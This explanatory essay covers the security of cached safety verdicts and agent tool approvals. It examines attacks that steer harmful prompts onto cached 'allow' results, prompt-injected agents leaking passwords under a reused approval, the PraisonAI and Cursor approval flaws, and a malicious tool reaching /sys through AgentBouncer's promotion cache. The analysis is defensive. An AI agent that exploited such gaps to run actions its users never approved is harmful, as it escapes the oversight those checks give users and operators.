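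Each check took 68.6 milliseconds, compared with 151.6 for the language-model judge. Liang and colleagues estimate that LaCache keeps 73% to 97% of the computational savings of an unprotected cache. The lower figure is for a service where 30% of questions match and answers are 128 tokens long, and the higher figure is for one where 90% match and answers are 1,024 tokens long.

These estimates assume that every match passes the check. If 7.2% fail and need a full answer, as in the main test with honest users, the same formula gives about 66% and 89%. When answers were only 32 tokens long and 10% of questions matched, LaCache used slightly more computation than having no cache.

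An operator might save work by checking only matches near the threshold. Liang and colleagues found that checking questions with similarities from 0.80 to 0.85 still let through 31% of the attacks that used altered unrelated prompts. Checking up to 0.90 stopped nearly all of them and kept 98% of benign hits, compared with 93% when LaCache checked every match. But their search for crafted prompts stopped once it reached a similarity of 0.85. An attacker who knew about an upper limit of 0.90 could search for prompts that score above it, and Wu, Wang and colleagues reached an average of 0.94 when they knew the embedding model.

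### Where LaCache is weak

The attack with a false background passage still hit 14% of the time, probably because the passage led the model to imitate the style of a normal answer. This rate comes from only 112 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 22%. Most attempts failed earlier because the model did not produce the harmful answer. Counting those failures, about 3% of all attempts succeeded, compared with about 22% without LaCache.

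An attacker can also ask for a normal answer first and put the harmful part after it, beyond the 20 tokens that LaCache compares. When Liang and colleagues optimised such prompts to match the target question, 17% of attempts succeeded from start to finish, whereas 33.5% would have succeeded without LaCache. Unoptimised prompts succeeded 15% of the time, only slightly less than the 17% without LaCache. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance, four attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success.

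Liang and colleagues judged that none of the 34 successful answers in the optimised version could plausibly replace the genuine answer. In 29, the genuine answer came first, and the harmful text often contradicted it. The other five contained refusals or no usable answer.

This is a fair defence when a person reads the answer and would notice the contradiction. It is weaker if the added part is a link or an advertisement, which needn't contradict anything, and it may not help at all if a program acts on the answer. However, the attacker in this test knew the embedding model. When Liang and colleagues tried the same prompts on four other models, only 23% to 65% still matched their target questions.

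A wrong answer that closely resembles the right one can also pass. Liang and colleagues give the example of a planted answer that Australia's capital is Sydney. Its similarity to the genuine answer was 0.824, above the threshold of 0.70. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the two answers are too similar.

### A cheap recheck for stored verdicts

LaCache's guarantee doesn't carry over directly to a filter that stores "allow" or "block". The argument that follows is reasoning, not a reported result.

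LaCache saves work because it samples only the first 20 tokens of a long answer. A plain classifier outputs only a verdict, so it has no opening to sample, and producing the verdict requires the full check that the cache was supposed to avoid. If the full check generates reasoning before its verdict, the opening may contain only a statement that it will examine the request. That opening could be the same for a harmless input and a harmful one, in which case the theorem's assumption about openings would fail.

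An attacker who steers a harmful prompt onto a stored "allow" also has more influence over what the model generates than one who uses a planting attack, because they write the new prompt. In a planting attack, an honest user's question produces the fresh opening, so the attacker can't influence it.

A service could run a small, separate classifier on the new input before reusing a cached "allow" verdict. If the classifier finds nothing wrong, the service reuses the verdict. Otherwise, it runs the full check. The classifier should read the whole input and anything the cache key leaves out, such as earlier messages. It can be less accurate than the full check, but it should make different mistakes from the embedding model.

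Suppose the classifier needs 1% of the computation of a full check, as in Na's comparison of small classifiers with reasoning guards. Suppose also that it misses 20% of crafted inputs and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. In the million-request example, successful attacks would fall from 800 to 160. The classifier would use as much computation as about 4,000 full checks, and the inputs it flagged would require about 8,600 more. The cache had saved about 400,000 full checks, so about 97% of the saving would remain.

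The 20% figure is doubtful because an attacker who can test inputs against the classifier may find some that evade both it and the embedding model. If the classifier missed 90% of these, 720 of the 800 attacks would still succeed. The operator should measure the miss rate on inputs crafted to evade both models, since testing with ordinary harmful prompts would greatly understate it.

Random full checks would help because an attacker can't learn to avoid them. If the service ran a full check on a random 5% of hits, an account with 20 crafted hits would have a 64% chance of being caught at least once. The checks would use up about 5% of the saving. They work best if accounts are hard to replace and a single success does little harm, because each crafted input would still have a 95% chance of getting through.

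## Reused approvals of agent actions

An AI agent does tasks by calling *tools*, programs that can read a file, run a command or send a message. Many agent systems check a call before it runs by asking the user or a second language model. If the system stores an approval and applies it to later calls, that approval is a cached allow, and a false hit lets an unapproved action run. A user who gets a wrong answer from a cache can ask again, but a deleted file or a sent message often can't be undone.

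### Why systems remember approvals

Agents often repeat tool calls. Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *ToolCaching* that more than 40% of tool calls in a set of movie-recommendation tasks were repeats. GitLab's *Duo should remember command/tool approvals*, a development plan for the company's coding assistant, reports that users want an approval to last for a whole session because debugging and testing involve running the same commands repeatedly. People who keep getting the same approval request also tend to stop reading it, a problem known as *approval fatigue*.

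Reviewing every agent action with a language model is slow. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a system in which a model reviews a coding agent's actions on the computer. Each review took 3.3 seconds and cost $0.00048. One coding task produced about 28,000 requests, so reviewing them all would have taken about 25 hours and cost $13.

Reusing an approval is riskier than reusing a result. If an agent asks twice to send the same message, a system that caches results returns the first result without sending the message again, but one that caches approvals sends it a second time. Zhai and colleagues store only results, and they exclude calls that change something, such as sending a message or making a payment. A cache of approvals can't exclude those calls, because they are the ones that most need approval. Reusing an approval can therefore be wrong even when two requests match exactly,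 since a user who approved paying an invoice once did not agree to pay it twice. Approvals for such actions should be valid for only one use.

### Similar commands, opposite decisions

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's calls with fixed rules and, in unclear cases, with a language model. Yang tested it on scenarios written so that each dangerous action closely resembles a harmless one. For example, a command that deletes a project's folder of downloaded packages is fine, but changing one argument would make it delete everything on the disk.

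A similarity score is a poor guide to whether an earlier approval should cover a new action. With the word-overlap score from the prize-message example, "delete all files in build" and "delete all files in home" score 4/6, although the second would erase the user's personal files. "Clear out the build directory" has the same purpose as the first instruction but scores only 1/9 against it. An embedding would handle the rewording better, but embedding caches have matched a question about market news to a stored order to sell shares.

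Commands that look different can also have the same effect. AgentTrust therefore rewrites disguised commands into a plain form before it applies its rules. When Yang turned this step off, the share of dangerous actions that the rules failed to block rose from 6.4% to 15.7% on a set of 630 scenarios. Yang had added rules after seeing which of these scenarios the system missed, so both figures may be lower than they would be on new scenarios. Disguise is less of a problem when stored approvals require an exact match, because a disguised command misses the cache and gets a full check. It matters more for stored refusals, since an agent can reword a refused action and get a second judgement.

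The right decision can change even when the command stays the same. Joos and Pradel give the example of adding a line to a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. The change is necessary if the user asked for a new terminal setting, but suspicious if the user asked the agent to update the documentation.

A key for agent actions may therefore need several parts.

| Part of the key | What can happen without it |
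|---|---|
| Tool | Approval to read a file also covers deleting it |
| Arguments | Approval to list a folder's contents covers every other command |
| Target | The same short file name refers to a different file after the agent changes folder |
| User's task | Approval given for installing software still applies when the agent is editing documentation |
| State of the target | The agent runs an approved script after someone has rewritten it |

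Each extra part also means more questions for the user or more work for the reviewing model.

### Tool names and exact arguments

PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building agents, cached approvals using only the tool's name as the key. OSV's *GHSA-ffp3-3562-8cv3* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that once a user had approved one harmless command, the agent could run any other command without further approval until it shut down.

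The approval prompt made this worse because it displayed the exact arguments and asked whether to run "this" tool, so a user would reasonably think they were approving a single command. PraisonAI also gave every command a copy of the agent's environment variables, which often include passwords for other services. After a user approved one harmless command, the agent could therefore reveal those passwords, for example if it followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document. The attacker didn't need to craft a collision, because all commands had the same key.

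OSV's entry recommends keying cached approvals for the riskiest tools on a hash of the tool's name and arguments. VulnCheck's *PraisonAI before 1.6.78 Tool Approval Cache Bypass* later reported the same fault, this time with file writes. It isn't clear whether the first fix was incomplete or the fault came back. OSV gives 4.5.128 as the first safe version of the package, but its list of affected versions ends at 1.5.145, so the two advisories may use different version numbering.

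GitLab's plan uses different keys for different tools. For tools it considers safe, such as those that search and read files, one approval covers every later use in the session. For tools that run commands or change files, the system stores a hash of the exact call, so approval to install a project's packages doesn't cover any other command. GitLab first tried storing approvals on the user's computer, but moved them to its servers because it thought this design might create security flaws.

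However, reading a file is not always safe. In Yang's benchmark, an agent may read a project's introduction, but reading a file of passwords should trigger a warning. One approval for the reading tool covers both, so GitLab's design depends on some later check to stop the agent from sending the passwords elsewhere.

Exact keys also bring back many of the approval prompts that users wanted to avoid, since even a slightly different command needs a new approval. GitLab has since added approvals for groups of commands, such as all commands that start with a package manager's name. This is convenient, but commands in the same group can have different effects. A package manager can do more than install packages, and installing a package can run its author's code. GitLab also lists a plan to reconsider how it groups tools, because the current groups don't reflect whether a tool reads, writes or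 deletes, but it has not started that work.

### Including the whole conversation

AgentTrust's model-based check uses a much more detailed key, a hash of the proposed action together with the conversation that led to it. It reuses a verdict only if both are identical, which prevents most false hits. But in a test with 100 artificial sessions of 50 turns each, the cache saved no work because none of the 5,000 lookups produced a hit, presumably because the conversation grew with every turn.

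AgentTrust divides the conversation into blocks and compares their hashes with those from the previous turn. If less than a fifth of the blocks have changed, and all the changes are at the end, the model receives only the new text, the proposed action and a summary of its last verdict. Otherwise, the model rereads everything. In the test, 88.6% of the checks were partial, which reduced the text sent to the model by about 87% compared with running without the cache.

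A partial check is safer than reusing a verdict because the model still judges every new action. But the model knows the earlier conversation only through the summary, which may leave out a detail that seemed harmless at the time and matters now. Each verdict also depends on a summary of the previous one, so an early mistake can affect later verdicts in the session. The figures for text saved don't measure how often this happens.

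Harm can also come from a series of actions that would each be acceptable alone. An agent might read a confidential file, convert it to another format and then send the result to an outside server. A cache that looks up each action separately could approve all three. AgentTrust checks for seven such dangerous sequences. Turning that feature off did not change accuracy in Yang's tests, but the tests cleared the history between scenarios and so contained no sequences for it to detect.

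### AgentBouncer

The systems above approve tool calls, but a call's description may not reveal everything the tool will do. In one of Joos and Pradel's examples, a tool's stated purpose is to check a file of code changes. It does this, but also secretly deletes a system file that stores group passwords. Both the call and the tool's reply look harmless.

AgentBouncer therefore checks *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. It pauses each call until it has decided whether to allow it. If it refuses, the program gets an ordinary "permission denied" error and can often continue running.

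The system describes each request by its operation, its *resource* (such as a file or web address) and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write. It then looks for a decision in this order:

1. The *exact cache* holds the model's earlier decisions, both allowed and refused, on identical requests.
2. A *fixed profile* contains 60 rules that allow common requests, such as running the computer's standard programs.
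3. The *promotion cache* holds approvals that the model has extended to everything below a folder or web address.
4. If nothing matches, the language model decides and the system stores the result.

Because of this order, a refusal has priority over an approval for a whole folder. If the model refuses access to one file and later approves the folder that contains it, an identical request for that file still gets the refusal.

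The model reads the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for it and the request itself. It refuses anything unsafe, however useful, and allows anything both safe and clearly necessary. For other requests, the less necessary one seems, the more confident the model must be that it is safe. When the model allows a request, it can also approve everything in a folder that contains the requested resource. Its instructions permit this only if all the contents are equally safe, as in a folder of temporary test files, and warn against approving folders that also contain passwords or unrelated material.

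Both caches last for a single run on one user task. Joos and Pradel don't reuse decisions across tasks because installing a system program may require much wider access than describing a code change.

On tasks without an attack, the system made an average of 28,167 decisions per run.

| Source of the decision | Decisions per run | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed profile | about 27,235 | 96.69% |
| The two caches | about 924 | 3.28% |
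| Language model | 7.8 | 0.03% |

The caches settled about 99% of the decisions that the profile did not cover. Sending those 924 requests to the model, at 3.3 seconds each, would have added about 50 minutes to a task. With the profile and caches, AgentBouncer increased the average time from 60 to 108 seconds.

### Attacks that got through

Joos and Pradel tested 85 harmful goals, each delivered in four ways: through an instruction added to the user's task, a malicious tool, a script planted on the computer, or code hidden in the project. Of the 340 attacks, 338 succeeded against an unprotected agent and 36 against one protected by AgentBouncer. Without an attack, the protected agent solved 73% of its programming tasks and the unprotected one solved 71%.

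Two simpler designs show why the system needs both a model and a check before the action. With the fixed profile alone, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8% of its tasks because it couldn't save its changes. AgentSentinel, an earlier system that reviews actions after they happen, let 34% of the attacks succeed. In 24 cases, it stopped the program only after the attack had done its full damage.

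Most of the 36 successful attacks were steps that don't look clearly harmful by themselves, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Only two succeeded because of the cache. One involved `/sys`, a large tree of folders where Linux provides information about the hardware and kernel. Early in the run, a harmless search tried to read a file there listing the active processors. The model allowed it and extended the approval to all of `/sys`. A malicious tool later read a different file in the tree, which records how much memory the system reserves for use after a crash. The promotion cache allowed this without calling the model.

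The processor file was in `/sys/devices/system/cpu`. An approval for that folder would have covered similar files but not the crash setting. The model instead went three levels higher, to a folder that had no single purpose and whose contents it had not examined.

This example did little harm, since the setting contains only an amount of memory and the model allowed the same request in some other tests when the cache was not involved. But Joos and Pradel adapted their attacks from a public collection of risky code, not from attempts to exploit the caches, so two failures in 340 do not measure how well the caches resist a determined attacker. Someone who knew about promotion could try to make the agent read a harmless file first, hoping the model would approve a folder containing something more valuable. The attack hit rate could then be much higher.

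Promotion is also broader than it may seem, because an approval to write files covers every operation that changes the folder's contents, including deletion. That makes sense for temporary files but could cause serious problems elsewhere.

The exact cache also has a gap, because its key doesn't include the text that a program writes to a file. An agent can therefore edit the same source file many times after one approval, which is useful, but a later edit may be harmful. A new full check would not necessarily help, because the model can't see the text either. Five of the 20 attacks that added malicious code to the terminal's startup file succeeded. Joos and Pradel suggest showing the model the text, but that would improve later decisions only if the cache key also included a hash of it. Otherwise, approval of one harmless line would still cover a different line.

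Web requests raise a similar issue. The model's input includes the data a program is trying to send, but the published lookup procedure identifies a request only by its operation, resource and mode. If the stored key leaves out the data, a program could get one message to a web address approved, then send a different one to the same address without review.

Storing refusals has a security advantage. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so an agent that could ask repeatedly might eventually get an approval. If the chance of a wrong approval were 10% each time, seven independent attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one. The exact cache prevents this by returning the original refusal to every identical request, but an agent can still try again by varying the request.

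### When the approved thing changes

An approval that was right when the user gave it can be wrong by the time the system uses it. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had this problem with connections to outside tools. It made these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and a project could include a file listing each tool server's name and the command to start it.

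Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied the user's approval only to the server's name. An attacker with access to a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace the command. Cursor would then run the new command every time the colleague opened the project, without requesting approval again.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the official record of the flaw, refers to Cursor's advisory, GHSA-24mc-g4xr-4395, and lists versions 1.2.4 and earlier as affected. The attacker needed write access to a project branch the victim was using, or some way to write files on the victim's computer. Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. In the researchers' tests of version 1.3, any change to the entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval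 prompt.

*Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security company Mindgard, describes a broader form of this problem in three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent asks once whether the user trusts a project folder. If the user agrees, the agent later loads changed settings from that folder without asking again, including settings that start programs. Mindgard reported this to the three developers in February 2026, and all of them decided it was not a security flaw.

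Anthropic and OpenAI disagree with Mindgard about what the user has approved. Anthropic held that trusting a folder includes trusting its future contents, and that users should rely on their normal review of code changes. OpenAI added that more prompts could cause approval fatigue, especially if several programming tools each requested approval for the same change.

Mindgard replies that the approval screen shows the project as it is now and doesn't mention future changes. People who had no access to the project when the user approved it may be able to change it later. Human reviewers can also miss one altered word in a large set of changes, especially if they don't know that the word starts a program.

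Mindgard has the stronger argument on settings that start programs, because these rarely change. Suppose a project receives 20 changes a day, but only one a month affects such settings. A system that asked for approval again after every change would interrupt the user up to 20 times a day, while one that monitored only those settings would do so about once a month. Approval fatigue is therefore a weak reason to monitor nothing, since choosing carefully what to monitor can keep interruptions rare.

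### Content hashes, expiry and scope

The usual remedy for a changed file is to store a cryptographic hash of its contents with the approval. Before using the approval, the system computes the hash again and, if it differs, asks the user to approve the file again. Mindgard recommends also hashing any scripts that the settings refer to, and showing the user what changed and who changed it. According to Mindgard's report, Codex already computes a fingerprint of a project's settings but doesn't use it to cancel an old approval.

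A content hash protects only what the system hashes. If an approved command downloads the latest version of a program, the program can change while the command stays the same. A tool on a remote server can also change its behaviour without changing the description stored on the user's computer. For downloaded programs, the system can require a particular version and check its hash. It can't do this for a remote server, so it has to check each action the tool requests.

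The system should also run the same copy it hashed. Otherwise, someone could replace the file after the check and before the program starts.

AgentBouncer doesn't hash scripts, and Joos and Pradel acknowledge that an approved script may run again on its cached approval after an attacker has rewritten it. The damage is more limited than in Cursor, because the rewritten script must still request access to files and networks from the operating system, and AgentBouncer checks those requests separately. However, actions covered by earlier approvals, such as writing to a promoted folder, need no new review.

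An expiry time limits how long an outdated approval can do harm, even if the system can't detect what changed. Zhai and colleagues suggest keeping stored results for 60 seconds for live data, five minutes for calculations and an hour for settled facts, and never reusing results for calls that change something. A language model identified these types and the other features the cache needed with nearly 90% accuracy. That may be good enough for caching weather reports, but a similar error rate would be dangerous if the labels decided how long permission to delete files lasts.

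A time limit doesn't end an approval when the user moves on to different work. If an approval lasts an hour and the user starts a new task after five minutes, the approval remains valid for another 55. Limiting each approval to one task prevents this if the system can detect when the task ends. That may be harder in a long conversation with an agent than in AgentBouncer's tests, where each run had a single task.

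| System | What has to match | How long the approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI, before the fix | Tool name | The rest of the agent's run |
| Cursor, before version 1.3 | Name of the tool server | No limit |
| Folder trust, as Mindgard describes it | Project folder | No limit |
| GitLab, commands and file changes | Tool and exact arguments | One session |
| AgentBouncer, exact cache | Operation, resource and mode | One task |
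| AgentBouncer, promotion cache | Operation or mode, and a folder or web address above the resource | One task |
| AgentTrust, stored verdicts | Action and whole conversation | A set time |

### Inferring one approval from another

A system can sometimes use an old decision to answer a new request without relying on similarity. In *The Secondary and Approximate Authorization Model and its Application to Bell-LaPadula Policies*, Crampton, Leung and Beznosov (2006) worked out when this is safe. They considered large companies where a central server decides who may use which files. If the server is slow or unavailable, a local program tries to infer the answer from its stored decisions.

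A request specifies who is asking, what they want to use, what they want to do with it, and the context, such as the time or place. Reusing a decision for an identical request is called *precise*, and working out a decision for a different request is called *approximate*. In the approximate case, the local program must be able to derive the answer from the structure of the access rules, not from a similarity score.

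Crampton and colleagues call the local program *safe* if the central server would also allow every request the program allows, and *consistent* if the server would also refuse every request the program refuses. A safe program may leave many requests undecided, but these can go to a full check, so safety is the essential property for cached approvals.

Write q ⇒ q′ if the rules guarantee that anyone allowed to make request q may also make request q′. The local program can then

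- allow q′ if it has a stored approval for some q with q ⇒ q′, and
- refuse q′ if it has a stored refusal for some q with q′ ⇒ q.

Suppose permission to edit a file always includes permission to read it. If the server has allowed Anna to edit the file, the program can allow her to read it. If the server has refused to let her read it, the program can refuse to let her edit it. Approval to read the file gives no information about whether she may edit it.

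The paper applies this to *Bell-LaPadula* rules, which protect secrets by giving every person and file a security level λ. A person s may read a file o if λ(s) ≥ λ(o), and may add to it without reading it if λ(s) ≤ λ(o). These rules stop people from reading files above their level or copying secrets into files below it.

Now suppose the local program doesn't know any of the levels but has stored three approvals. Anna may read file X, Ben may add to file X, and Ben may read file Y. It follows that

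λ(Anna) ≥ λ(X) ≥ λ(Ben) ≥ λ(Y),

so Anna may read file Y, although the server has never considered that request. In early tests, Crampton and colleagues found that such inferences increased the hit rate by up to 30% compared with exact reuse. Their inference covers only the rules about levels. The complete Bell-LaPadula model also requires the person to have individual permission for the file, which the levels don't reveal.

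This chain can be any length without becoming less reliable, because "at least as high as" carries over from one step to the next. Chained similarity matches can drift away from the item that received a full check, because similarity doesn't carry over in this way.

Some agent actions have this kind of structure, but many don't. The following examples apply the theory to agents and are not results from the paper.

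| Stored decision | New request | Can the system infer the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed to read and write a file | Read the same file | Yes |
| Allowed only to write to a file | Read the same file | No |
| Allowed to read one file in a folder | Read another file there | Only if a written rule treats the whole folder alike |
| Allowed to pay a supplier $80 | Pay the same supplier $50 | Yes, if the only rule is a limit on each payment |
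| Allowed to run a command | Run it with an extra option | No, because the option may change its effect |
| Refused permission to read a password file | Send a copy of the file to a server | Yes, refuse, because copying it requires reading it |

If the payment example also has a daily limit, the system has to add up the payments already made, because ten payments of $50 could exceed the limit even though each one is acceptable alone.

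The theory also assumes that the full check follows fixed rules. A language model may let an agent edit a file but then refuse to let it read the same file, so its answers may not follow any consistent order. Even reusing an approval for an identical request may be unsafe if circumstances have changed. If a script has been rewritten since it was approved, the same command to run it is a different request for safety purposes.

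AgentBouncer's promotion cache infers from the folder structure without a rule that would make the inference safe. After a request for one file, the model treated everything in `/sys` as equally harmless to read, although no policy established this. By contrast, a rule in the fixed profile that lets any program read a particular folder does cover every file in it, because the profile's author decided that it should.

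A stricter design could combine the two. The operator would list folders whose contents are all equally safe, and the model could extend an approval only to a folder on the list. The request for the crash setting would then have gone to the model unless the operator had listed all of `/sys`. The change would produce more misses. If it doubled model reviews from 7.8 to 15.6 per task, each task would take about 26 seconds longer.
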